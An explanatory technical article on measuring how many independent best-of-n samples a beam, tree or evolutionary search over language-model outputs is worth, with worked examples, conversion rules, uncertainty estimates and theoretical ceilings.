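# Converting sequential search budgets into equivalent best-of-n sample counts

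## What does it mean to say that a search was worth a million samples?

A language model usually gives different outputs when it runs twice on the same prompt, because it picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a weighted list. Developers can use this to get better answers without retraining the model, by generating several outputs, scoring them, and keeping the best. Best-of-n sampling does this with n independent outputs. Beam search, tree search and evolutionary search use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to generate next, and on hard problems they can reach better answers with fewer attempts. Several people have proposed measuring this advantage by the number of independent samples best-of-n would need to match what the search found. If a search made a few hundred attempts and best-of-n would need a million samples to match its result, the search was worth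 a million samples.

Any such comparison starts from the base distribution, the distribution of outputs a model gives for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, with no selection. Changing the prompt or the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) changes the base distribution. The score is the number that ranks the candidates. It may come from a reward model (a second neural network that predicts how good an answer is), a test suite that counts how many tests a program passes, or an objective function such as the program's running time. The budget is the number of candidates, model calls or tokens a search uses.

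One toy task can illustrate all four methods. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a six-digit string, with every digit from 0 to 9 equally likely in every place. The base distribution then consists of a million strings, each with a probability of one in a million. The score is the sum of the digits, so the best output, 999999, scores 54, and the average output scores 27.

### How the four methods differ

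Best-of-n draws n complete strings, adds up the digits of each, and returns the string with the highest sum. A hundred draws give a slightly better than even chance of a sum of 44 or more. *ReProbe* (2025) describes the general method for reasoning problems as sampling N whole chains of reasoning, scoring each, and taking the final answer from the highest-scoring one. The draws are independent, so they can all run at once.

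Beam search scores unfinished outputs. On the toy task, it might draw ten first digits and keep the two highest, then draw five second digits for each and keep the best two of the ten resulting pairs. It repeats this until the strings have six digits. This takes sixty digit draws, the same number as writing ten complete strings. Beam search can guide the reasoning along the way if something can score a half-finished answer. For mathematics and similar tasks, that is often a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that best-of-n cannot guide the reasoning because it evaluates only final responses.

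Tree search also works on partial outputs, but it can return to a branch it left earlier. Its best-known form, Monte Carlo tree search, treats each partial string as a node, with a branch for each possible next digit. *AIRL-S* (2025) describes the procedure for language models. At each node, the search follows the branch with the largest value of μ + α√(ln V / v), where μ is the estimated reward along that branch, V is the number of visits to the node, v is the number of visits to the branch, and α is a constant (1.25 by default). The square root is large for branches that the search has seldom tried, so it occasionally tries 7 as the first digit even if 9 has scored better. At the edge of the explored tree, the search generates new steps, continues each one to a complete output, scores that output, and updates its estimates for the nodes above. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional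 Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses the term "tree search" slightly more broadly, to include beam search.

Evolutionary search goes back to complete outputs, but it builds new ones from old ones. It keeps an archive of good candidates, puts one or more of them in the prompt, and has the model write a proposal, which is a new candidate that may improve on them. Given 947281, whose digits sum to 31, the model might write 947289, whose digits sum to 39, and the search would add it to the archive. *EvoFlux* (2026) searches over workflows of tool calls for small models and directs its changes at the steps that failed. Because the prompt contains earlier candidates, the proposals don't come from the base distribution, unlike the continuations in a beam search, which are sampled from it one step at a time.

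A method named after best-of-n can still be a sequential search. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) builds up to evolutionary search from a baseline called "Sequential BoN", in which the model always revises the best program so far. This baseline is a sequential search in the sense used here, because an earlier score decides what the model sees next.

### Rarity, counted in bits

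Any search method returns an output with some score s. The tail probability p(s) is the chance that a single draw from the base distribution scores at least s. Tail probabilities quickly become very small, so it is convenient to take a logarithm and define the bits of selection as log₂(1/p(s)).

If there are eight equally likely outcomes, a process that reaches the second best has two of the eight at or above its result. That is 1 in 4, which counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome counts as 3 bits, because only 1 in 8 is that good. Reaching the fifth from the bottom counts as 1 bit, because half of the outcomes are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the result.

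On the digit task, 924 of the million strings sum to 48 or more. That is about one in 1,082, so a search that returns a sum of 48 has achieved roughly 10.1 bits. Only one string in the million, 999999, sums to 54, so a search that returns it has achieved 19.9 bits.

A search that returned 999999 was worth a million samples in this sense, but only roughly, because a million draws might not include that string. *The power of selection* (2022), an essay on the mathematics of picking the best of many draws, shows that n draws have a chance of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of including a one-in-n result. A million draws would therefore miss 999999 more than a third of the time, and a 95% chance of getting it would take about three million. An equivalent sample count always needs a stated rule for what counts as a match.

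### Where the idea came from

The measure predates today's language models. In *Optimization* (September 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the power of any process that steers toward a goal, whether a car designer or natural selection. He took all the possible states that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divided their total size by the size of the whole space of states. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction gives the power in bits, so an optimizer with 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target. *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008) restated the definition and noted that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need many more than a trillion shuffles to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. It also specified that the number measures how improbable the result is under a prior that describes how things would go without any optimization.

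Both posts are now on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, whose wiki restates Yudkowsky's share of a space as a number of random draws. The wiki's entry *Optimization* describes a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take "a million random tries" to equal or beat, and assigns it 19.9 bits. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, quoted this wording and asked exactly what a million random tries meant. He added that a solution can be much harder to find without being much better.

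A commenter on a June 2012 post on the same forum put the idea in the form closest to an equivalent sample count. The commenter imagined a process that generates N options at random and chooses the best, then asked how likely each value of N is, given the observed choice. The N that makes the observed choice most likely is a natural summary of how strong the selection was, and it need not be a whole number. The commenter also gave a formula, which statisticians know from the theory of the largest of several random draws.

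In *A universal score for optimizers*, the forum user levin (2018) recast the measure as a contest between an agent and a bot that picks a single action at random. The agent's "C-score" is the negative logarithm of the chance that the bot does at least as well. If the task is to name a number from 1 to 10, the higher the better, and the agent names 8, the bot has a three in ten chance of doing at least as well, so the C-score is 1.7 bits. Moving from the top 10% of outcomes to the top 1% adds about 3.3 bits, as does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. As levin notes, the C-score does not depend on how much computing power the agent used. Neither does the equivalent sample count, which describes only the result of a search. Yudkowsky also treated results and resources separately, and suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

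Levin's bot treats all actions alike. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a more general default, a probability distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The bits then measure how unlikely the default is to do as well as the agent did.

For most of the things Yudkowsky had in mind, nobody can write down the default distribution that a result is compared with. He introduced his measure with a Toyota Corolla and all the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and no one will ever draw one of those arrangements at random and test it. A language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings has its own default, the base distribution, and anyone with access to the model can sample from it. The choice of default greatly changes the count. A passable sonnet is extremely unlikely among shuffled letters but ordinary for a model trained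 on thousands of poems, so a search that returned one would be worth an enormous number of samples under the first default and almost none under the second.

### What people want the number for

Researchers usually compare searches by fixing the budget and comparing the scores. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) does this with GPT-5 proposing ideas in an environment based on nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models. The evolutionary search made proposals in batches of 80, and its first three batches were compared with best-of-80, best-of-160 and best-of-240, respectively. The two methods scored about the same at the first batch, and the search scored higher from the second batch on.

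That is enough to say which method won, but it is harder to say how much the win is worth, because scores come in the units of the task. With 18 candidates per query and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, *EvoFlux* reports a score of 3.94 for its evolutionary search and 3.91 for the best of 18 random picks. (The picks came from the search's own pool of candidates, which is not true best-of-n, as the paper makes clear, so the figures only illustrate the problem with units.) The gap of 0.03 is trivial if twenty random picks would have closed it, but large if it would have taken two thousand. A count of samples means the same thing for a tool workflow, a proof and a training script, however each is scored. Levin wanted the C-score for much the same purpose, so that he could say that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess.

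People also want the number because they know more about best-of-n than about the alternatives. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points to existing theoretical guarantees for best-of-n and says that the theoretical analysis of beam search "remains limited". A conversion might let people apply some of what they know about best-of-n to other searches. Suppose a team has checked the outputs its reward model picks from sets of 1,000 independent samples and found that they are good answers. The team then runs a beam search with the same reward model, and the search turns out to be worth 50,000 samples. This is stronger selection than the team has checked, and some of the high scores may now come from flaws in the reward model that best-of-1,000 was too weak to expose. The count would give the team a reason to check for such flaws, but it would not by itself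 show that the beam search carries the same risk as best-of-50,000.

All of these uses require a meaningful equivalent count, which does not always exist. If the toy model's base distribution never produced a 9, best-of-n could not return 999999 for any n. An evolutionary search might still find it, because the archive in its prompt changes what the model writes. No number of samples from the base distribution would then be equivalent to the search. So one question is when an equivalent count exists, and when it is reliable enough to compare with another.

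The equivalent count can be so large because a search can select each part of an answer separately. *The power of selection* gives a small example, a normally distributed quantity that is the sum of two independent parts, one of which accounts for two thirds of the variance. Picking the best of 100 whole samples gives a result with a rarity of about one in 145. Picking the best of 100 for each part separately and adding the two winners gives about one in 3,100. Both procedures draw each part 100 times, but the second result is about twenty times rarer, even with only two parts. A long answer from a language model has hundreds of places where a search can choose, so the equivalent count can exceed any number of samples that anyone could draw.

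## How is a search result converted into a sample count?

Most ways of converting a search result into a sample count use only the result's percentile u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. If a search returns an output at the 99.99th percentile, u is 0.9999 and the tail probability p is 0.0001, so one draw in 10,000 from the base distribution would score at least as high. Converting u into a sample count requires knowing which percentiles best-of-n reaches.

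### The percentiles that best-of-n reaches

A single draw from the base distribution is equally likely to land at any percentile. For example, it has a 30% chance of landing in the bottom 30%, because that range holds 30% of the probability. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formal proof, which assumes that scores vary continuously, so that no two outputs tie.

The best of n independent draws falls at or below percentile u only if all n draws do. Each draw does so with probability u, so the probability that all of them do is uⁿ. With 100 draws, the probability that the best one falls in the bottom 99% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

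This is the Beta(n, 1) distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives it the same way and gives its density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, which measures how concentrated the probability is around each percentile. The best of n draws has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), so the best of nine averages the 90th percentile and the best of 99 averages the 99th.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that this derivation uses only the ranking of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score, for example, would not change any of the percentiles.

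### Four rules for a match

If a single draw has probability p of scoring at least as well as the search did, the chance that at least one of n independent draws does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three of the four common conversion rules come from this setup.

The first is the expected waiting time, the average number of draws it takes to get one as good as the search result. This is 1/p, or 10,000 in the example. The second is the number of draws that gives a 50% chance of a match. Solving for n gives ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or about 6,900. This is lower than the average wait because a few very long waits pull the average up. The third is the number of draws that gives a 95% chance, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 30,000.

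The fourth rule is maximum likelihood, which treats the search's output as the winner of a best-of-N run and picks the N that makes that output most likely. The density at u = 0.9999 is 99 for N = 100, 905 for N = 1,000, 3,680 for N = 10,000 and only 4.5 for N = 100,000. It peaks at an intermediate N because a run with a small N would rarely get this high and a run with a very large N would usually get higher. The logarithm of the density, ln N + (N − 1) ln u, has slope 1/N + ln u with respect to N, so the peak is at N = −1/ln u. For the example this is 9,999.5, practically the same as the waiting time.

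| Rule | Formula | Output at the 99.99th percentile | Output at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected waiting time | 1/p | 10,000 | 2 |
| Even odds of a match | ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) | about 6,900 | 1 |
| 95% odds of a match | ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) | about 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | −1/ln u | about 10,000 | 1.4 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so every rule gives a constant divided by p. The constants are 1, 0.69, 3.0 and 1. For a single rare output, the choice of rule changes the count by a factor of 4.3 at most, or about two bits of selection, but the rules can disagree by orders of magnitude when a search's results vary a lot from run to run. A factor of 4.3 hardly matters when the count is in the billions, but it could easily reverse a close comparison between two searches if their developers used different rules.

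It can also make plain best-of-n look better than it is. The median output of best-of-1,000 sits at a percentile of about 99.93. The even-odds rule converts this back to 1,000, the number of samples drawn, but the waiting-time and maximum-likelihood rules give about 1,440, and the 95% rule gives about 4,320. A search's count under the 95% rule is therefore comparable with best-of-n's count under the same rule, not with the raw number of samples.

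Engineers were using the formula for the chance of a match long before language models. In *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, Lau and Ho (1997) worked on choosing designs for systems such as factories and communication networks, where simulating one design is slow and noisy. They built on ordinal optimization, a framework Ho and other colleagues had proposed earlier, in which the goal is to find a design in, say, the top 5% rather than the best one. With 1,000 designs drawn uniformly at random, the chance of missing the top 5% is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. Relaxing the goal from the top 0.005% to the top 5% cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1,000, from about 60,000 designs to 59 for a 95% chance of success.

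Calculating an equivalent sample count uses the same arithmetic in reverse, starting with how good the result was and solving for the number of samples. Lau and Ho also warned, much as Stuart Armstrong did, that the top 5% of designs may not be in the top 5% of performance values, since many designs can have nearly the same performance.

### How little one run says about N

The maximum-likelihood rule also gives a way to measure its uncertainty. Suppose a search behaves like best-of-N, so that its percentile u is at or below any value t with probability t^N. The quantity −N ln u is greater than x exactly when u is less than e^(−x/N), which happens with probability e^(−x). So −N ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1 for any N.

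The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.025 to 3.69. Dividing both ends by −ln u, which is 0.0001 in the example, gives a 95% interval for N from about 250 to about 37,000. The best estimate is 10,000, but a search worth 300 samples could have got this result with a little good luck, as could one worth 35,000 with a little bad luck. The upper end of the interval is about 146 times the lower end, no matter how rare the output is.

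The example takes the percentile u as known exactly, so this uncertainty comes entirely from the randomness of a single run. Only repeating the search can reduce it.

With m independent runs at percentiles u₁ to uₘ, the log-likelihoods add, and the same calculation gives N = m / Σ(−ln uᵢ). Suppose five runs reach percentiles of 99.9, 99.95, 99.98, 99.99 and 99.999. The values of −ln u sum to about 0.00181, so the estimate is 5/0.00181, or about 2,800, with a 95% interval of about 900 to 5,700.

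Converting each run separately and averaging the counts would be a mistake. The five runs give about 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which average 23,600, mostly because of the one lucky run. More runs would not fix this, because the average has no finite expected value and an even luckier run would eventually raise it again.

The relative error of the pooled estimate from m runs falls roughly as 1/√m. Ten runs give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the estimate, and a hundred runs narrow it to about 0.8 to 1.2 times. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish a search worth 1,000 samples from one worth 10,000, but not from one worth 1,300.

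The conversion assumes that the search's percentiles follow the same curve as those of best-of-N for some N. A search that does very well in half its runs and gets stuck in the other half violates this assumption. For example, if two runs land at the 50th and 99.9999th percentiles, the formula gives N = 2.9, which describes neither run. The result is this low because the poor run contributes 0.69 to the sum and the excellent one contributes almost nothing.

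### Matching the expected score

A team that will use only the final output may care more about its score than its rarity. The team can look for the n at which best-of-n's expected score equals the search's average score. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* writes the expected score as an average over percentiles, ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, where Q(u) is the score at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. *OrderGrad* (2026) generalizes this formula to the second best of n draws, the third best, and so on.

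The formula includes Q, so knowing only the outputs' ranks is no longer enough to apply it. Three scoring methods that rank the same outputs identically illustrate this. In each case, the search returns the output at the 99.99th percentile.

- The score is the percentile itself, on a scale from 0 to 100. The search scores 99.99, and best-of-n scores 100n/(n + 1) on average, so they match at n = 9,999.
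- The chance of a draw scoring above s is e^(−s). The search scores 9.21, and best-of-n scores about ln n + 0.58 on average, so they match at about 5,600.
- The chance of a draw scoring above s is 1/s², for s of 1 or more. The search scores 100, and best-of-n scores about √(πn) on average, so they match at about 3,200.

The count falls because rare draws score increasingly far above the rest. In the third case, a few best-of-n runs get very high scores that pull up the average, so the average reaches 100 with fewer samples. The second score is twice the logarithm of the third. Someone who plots the results on a logarithmic scale and averages the logarithms would therefore get a count of 5,600 instead of 3,200, even though the search and the model are the same.

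The expected score of best-of-n also depends on the whole base distribution, including the part above the search's own score. Two base distributions could be identical up to the 99.99th percentile and differ only above it. The four rules based on percentiles would give the same counts for both, but the expected score of best-of-n would differ, because several thousand draws often include one above that percentile.

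In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) drew on a pool of 8,000 independent attempts per task and used exact formulas to compute the average best score over all subsets of a given size. This avoids the noise of drawing subsets at random. They used the resulting curve of best score against sample count to compare scores at equal cost, but the sample count at which the curve reaches a search's score can also serve as that search's equivalent count. The curve ends at the size of the pool and gets harder to read as it flattens. On the percentile scale above, a score of 99.98 corresponds to 4,999 samples and a score of 99.99 to 9,999, so an error of 0.01 in the average score can double the count.

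### Searches that succeed only some of the time

In many tasks, an output either succeeds or fails, such as a proof that a checker accepts or rejects. The simplest sample count is then q/p, where q is the probability that one run of the search succeeds and p is the probability that one draw from the base distribution does. If p is one in 10,000 and q is 30%, one run is equivalent to 3,000 samples, in the sense that 3,000 draws would produce as many successes on average.

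A second formula finds how many draws have the same chance of at least one success as the search. Solving 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = q gives n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3,570 here. The ratio and this formula give nearly the same count when q is small, but the gap widens as q grows. For a search that succeeds 95% of the time, the ratio gives 9,500 and the second formula about 30,000. For a search that never fails, the ratio gives 10,000, but the second formula gives no finite answer because no number of random draws makes success certain.

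*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) uses the logarithm of this ratio as its main measure of a search and calls it active information. One example in the paper is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have a chance of 8 in 100,000 of opening it. If the searcher knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. The ratio is 32, so the hint supplies log₂ 32 = 5 bits of active information. Without the hint, a searcher would need 256 different guesses to have the same chance.

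Dembski and Marks also calculated that Q random queries supply about log₂ Q bits of active information as long as success remains unlikely, because they multiply the chance of success by about Q. Going from 512 queries to 1,024 therefore adds one bit. Reversing this calculation gives the equivalent sample count, which is 2^b for a search with b bits of active information. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) instead treats a better search as equivalent to random sampling on a smaller search space. In the lock example, that space is the 3,125 combinations with even digits. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) gives ways to estimate active information from repeated independent runs, which is how anyone would have to find q in practice.

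The measure has a controversial history. Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show evidence of a designer, and he presented the 2009 paper as support for that view. Commenting on a draft, Tellgren (2007) had already noted in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* that the plain ratio was an obvious way to measure a search, and that Dembski and Marks had taken its logarithm and renamed it "information". The new name adds nothing to the ratio, though that does not make the measure wrong.

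The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Dembski and Marks compare a search with uniform random guessing, which they justify by the absence of prior knowledge. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2007) objected in the title of his reply that a uniform distribution is a model assumption. There is no obvious reason to think that all DNA sequences are equally likely starting points in nature. Dembski and Marks themselves allowed that "Other baselines can be used", and the objection is much weaker when the baseline is a language model's base distribution.

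Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, accepted the arithmetic but disputed its implications. His example was Richard Dawkins's Weasel program, which starts from a string of random letters. In each generation it copies the whole string with random changes and keeps the copy that most resembles the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". Random typing would take about 10⁴⁰ tries to produce the phrase, and one version of the program takes about 728, which gives about 124 bits of active information. Felsenstein argued that these bits come from a smooth fitness surface, where sequences close to a good one are often good too, and that ordinary physics could explain this smoothness without a designer. A large number of bits therefore shows only that the search did much better than the baseline, not where the advantage came from.

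*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015), a critique of a later paper that Dembski and Marks wrote with Winston Ewert, shows how easily a search can get a high score. In its example, a climber starts at a random DNA sequence 1,000 bases long, looks at all 3,000 sequences that differ from it by one base, and moves to the fittest. A single step multiplies its chance of hitting the fittest sequence of all by about 3,001, a gain of 11.6 bits, whatever the fitness surface looks like. This gain comes entirely from the budget, because the step requires examining 3,001 sequences, and a random sampler that examined as many would have about the same chance.

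### The exchange rate

Dividing the equivalent sample count by the search's budget gives an exchange rate, the number of independent samples that each unit of budget is equivalent to. For one step of the climber, the rate is 1. For the Weasel program, it is 10⁴⁰ divided by 728, or roughly 10³⁷ random tries for each try the program makes.

Dembski and Marks also divided by the budget, but they divided the bits rather than the sample count to get active information per query. By that measure, best-of-n looks worse as n grows. Two random queries supply half a bit each, while 1,024 supply about 10 bits in total, or 0.01 bits each. Dividing the sample count gives best-of-n an exchange rate of about 1 at any budget, which makes it a more useful reference point.

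The unit of the budget can change whether a search appears to beat independent sampling. Suppose an evolutionary search made 200 proposals and returned the output at the 99.99th percentile. By maximum likelihood it was worth 10,000 samples, so the exchange rate is 50 samples per proposal. But a proposal usually uses more tokens than an independent sample, because its prompt contains earlier programs. Oved and colleagues found that it used 5.7 times as many on average. At that ratio, 200 proposals use as many tokens as 1,140 independent samples, and the exchange rate falls to 8.8. If the search had been worth only 1,000 samples, it would have beaten independent sampling when counted in candidates, with a rate of 5, but its rate counted in tokens would have been 0.88, so the team would have done better to spend the tokens on independent samples.

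Counting model calls instead of proposals includes the retries that some proposals need, but it still doesn't account for the search's longer prompts. Each call in the search has a longer prompt than a call that draws a fresh sample.

The uncertainty in N carries over to the exchange rate. For a single run of 200 proposals that reaches the 99.99th percentile, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 184 samples per proposal. Counted in tokens, the interval is 0.22 to 32. Because that range includes 1, one run is not enough to tell whether the search was better or worse than independent sampling with the same number of tokens, even with a result this rare.

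An exchange rate measured at one budget may not hold at another. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks with different numbers of seeds (independent runs of the whole search) and iterations. The ranking of the strategies changed with the budget, and on one task the strategy that was worst with one seed was best with forty. If each strategy behaved like best-of-N for some fixed N, adding seeds should not change the ranking. Keeping the best of k runs of the same length would turn u^N into u^(kN), multiplying both the sample count and the budget by k, so the exchange rate would stay the same. The reversal suggests that at least one strategy had results too uneven for a single N to describe, perhaps because most of its runs were mediocre and a few were excellent.

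## Why can a short sequential search equal an astronomical number of samples?

The Weasel program took 728 tries to produce a phrase that would take about 10⁴⁰ tries by random typing. Ratios this large come from feedback partway through the work. A search with such feedback can get one part of an answer right, keep it, and move on to the next, so the total number of tries is the sum of the tries spent on each part. In best-of-n, the probabilities of getting each part right multiply, because a single sample has to get every part right.

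### Twenty steps with ten options each

Suppose an answer has 20 steps. At each step the model picks one of 10 equally likely options, and only one of them is right. A sample has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of getting every step right, so by the waiting-time rule best-of-n needs about 10²⁰ complete samples. Drawing them at a billion samples per second would take about 3,200 years.

If a checker marks each step right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, the search can redraw each step until it is right and then move on. Each step takes 10 draws on average, so the whole 20-step answer takes about 200 draws. Ten complete samples also contain 200 steps, so the search uses about the same budget as ten samples to get a result that would take best-of-n 10²⁰ samples.

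The gain shrinks quickly as the checks get further apart. If the checker works only on blocks of five steps, the search has to get all five right at once, which takes 10⁵ draws of the block on average. The four blocks together take 4 × 10⁵ block-draws. In general, checking every b steps takes (20/b) × 10ᵇ block-draws of b steps each.

| Steps between checks | Average block-draws | Average step-draws |
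|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

If an answer is checked only at the end, the whole answer is one block. The search then draws complete samples until one is right, so it has no advantage over best-of-n sampling.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same waste in best-of-n. Best-of-n finishes every attempt, even after an early mistake, and may generate the same correct steps repeatedly. In the example, nine out of ten samples fail at the first step, but best-of-n still generates the other 19 steps for each. A score for partial answers lets a search abandon a failing attempt or return to an earlier point that looked promising. Xiang and colleagues note that these two operations are enough to build any tree search.

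Sequential search also gains more than best-of-n from extra budget. Suppose the score is the number of right steps before the first mistake. Best-of-n gains about one step each time n grows tenfold, so a thousand samples typically reach three right steps and a million reach six. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, derives this kind of logarithmic return from the size of the search space, which grows exponentially with the number of components in a plan. Sequential search with a check after every step has linear returns, because each further step takes another 10 draws.

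Real checkers make mistakes, but much of the gain remains. Suppose the checker always passes the right option and also passes 1% of the wrong ones. A step that passes is right 92% of the time, and the search gets all 20 steps right in 18% of its runs. By the success ratio q/p, one run is equivalent to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ samples. If the checker instead passes half of the wrong options, a step that passes is right only 18% of the time, and a run almost never succeeds. But each step is still 1.82 times as likely to be right as in an ordinary sample, which compounds over 20 steps to make the run about 156,000 times as likely to succeed. The run uses about 36 step-draws, fewer than two complete samples would.

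Without checks during generation, a cleverer algorithm may not help. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a task of generating a string of D binary digits that satisfies a constraint, and proves that every algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average to do it. The constraint can be as simple as fixing the string's parity (whether it has an odd or even number of ones). The task is hard because the model's behavior depends on a hidden string, and a query gives no information about that string unless the two match exactly. The paper also shows that generation can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, even when a finished string is easy to check and the model gives every string some chance.

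### A ceiling for searches that draw every step from the base model

The search in the 20-step example draws each step from the base model and only selects which steps to keep. There is a limit to how much any search of this kind can raise the probability of a given result.

A tree of depth T in which every node has k children has k^T leaves, each a complete output. Each child is a step drawn from the model given the steps above it. The leaf at any fixed position, such as the one reached by always following the third branch, is therefore an ordinary sample from the base distribution.

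Let E be any set of outputs, such as all correct answers, and let P(E) be the chance that one base sample belongs to it. The chance that at least one leaf belongs to E can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate leaves, which is k^T × P(E). This holds even though the leaves are not independent, since neighbors share their early steps. A selection rule can only return a leaf in the tree, so no rule can raise the chance of E by more than a factor of k^T, however good its scores are.

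Searching a tree with two children per node and 20 levels can equal at most about a million samples, one for each leaf. With ten children per node, the ceiling is 10²⁰. A search with good feedback may visit only a few hundred nodes of the larger tree and can still get most of the benefit of sampling every leaf, because rejecting a wrong first step rules out a tenth of the tree.

The ceiling is often more useful when stated in terms of the budget. Suppose a search makes B step-draws, numbered 1 to B in order, and can extend any earlier node at any point. A finished output consists of T of these draws in increasing order, since each step comes after the one it extends. There are "B choose T" ways to pick T numbers out of B.

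For any one of these picks, say draws 3, 8, 15 and so on, the search's choices determine whether the draws form a chain. But the search has to choose which node to extend before it sees what the model writes there, so each new step is still a fresh draw from the base model. The chance that this pick forms a complete output in E is therefore at most P(E). Adding up this bound over all the picks shows that the search's chance of producing an output in E is at most (B choose T) × P(E).

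For B = 200 step-draws and T = 20 steps, "B choose T" is about 1.6 × 10²⁷, or 90 bits. Using the same 200 step-draws for ten independent 20-step samples could multiply the chance of E by at most ten.

In the 20-step example, a search that stops after 200 step-draws finishes the answer about 53% of the time, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the chance for one sample. This ratio can't get much closer to the ceiling because the search's chance of success can't exceed 1. If each step had 1,000 options instead of 10, the search would almost always fail, but it would still succeed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ times as often as a single sample. That is close to the ceiling, so no general bound in terms of B and T alone could be much lower.

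T is the number of points where the search can choose, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens in the answer. With 200 draws, the ceiling is 200 for one choice, about 2.5 billion for five and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for ten. A search over long essays that generates 200 sections and chooses among them at five points can therefore make any outcome at most about 2.5 billion times more likely, regardless of section length. The inequality holds for any set of outputs, so it limits the increase in probability for harmful outputs as well as correct ones.

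Every leaf of a tree search is an ordinary sample, so the search can't find anything that best-of-n could never find. Xiang and colleagues write that tree search "in theory" brings no fundamental shift in capability over parallel sampling, though it may be much more efficient. They cite a modest gain from an experiment by Yao and others on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Tree search needed nearly four times less budget than parallel sampling. The gain may be modest partly because the puzzle takes only three operations, which leaves little room for gains to compound.

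### Matching a hundred bits by mutation

Evolutionary search gets its feedback from scores that rise when part of a candidate improves, because it generates complete candidates and has no partial answers to check.

Suppose the target is a string of 100 bits and the score is the number of bits that match it. A random string matches about 50. A simple algorithm copies the current string, flips each bit with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. When j bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy fixes exactly one of them and changes nothing else is about j/(100e), or j/272. The average wait for such a copy is at most about 272/j evaluations, which is about 5 when 50 bits are wrong and 270 when one is.

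These waits add up to about 1,220 evaluations, close to the 1,250 given by the usual formula, e·n·ln n, for a string of n = 100 bits. Random sampling would take 2¹⁰⁰ draws on average, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is about 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second.

| Correct bits | Average evaluations (upper estimate) | Equivalent sample count | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 35 | 5.1 |
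| 75 | 185 | 3.5 million | 21.8 |
| 90 | 425 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 55.9 |
| 100 | 1,220 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

The evaluation counts are upper estimates because they ignore copies that fix several bits at once, which are fairly common early on. Random sampling reaches 60 correct bits about as quickly as the search does. By 75 bits, the search matches thousands of random samples per evaluation. The last ten bits take about two thirds of all the evaluations, but they multiply the equivalent sample count by about 2 × 10¹³ because so few strings score that high.

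A language model that revises earlier programs is very different from a program that flips random bits. The model may fix several faults in one proposal, or break something that worked. Its proposals also don't come from the base distribution, so the ceilings for tree search don't apply to it.

### How the tail of the scores changes the count

The equivalent count depends on how quickly high scores become rare. If scores are Gaussian, the probability of a score at least 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. At 10 standard deviations, it is about 1 in 10²³. Doubling the distance therefore raises the count to nearly its fourth power.

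For a power-law tail, the count grows much more slowly. If the chance of a draw scoring above s is 1/s², then a score of 100 corresponds to 10,000 samples and 200 to 40,000. Doubling the score always quadruples the count. An exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding s is e^(−s), falls between the two, and doubling the score squares the count.

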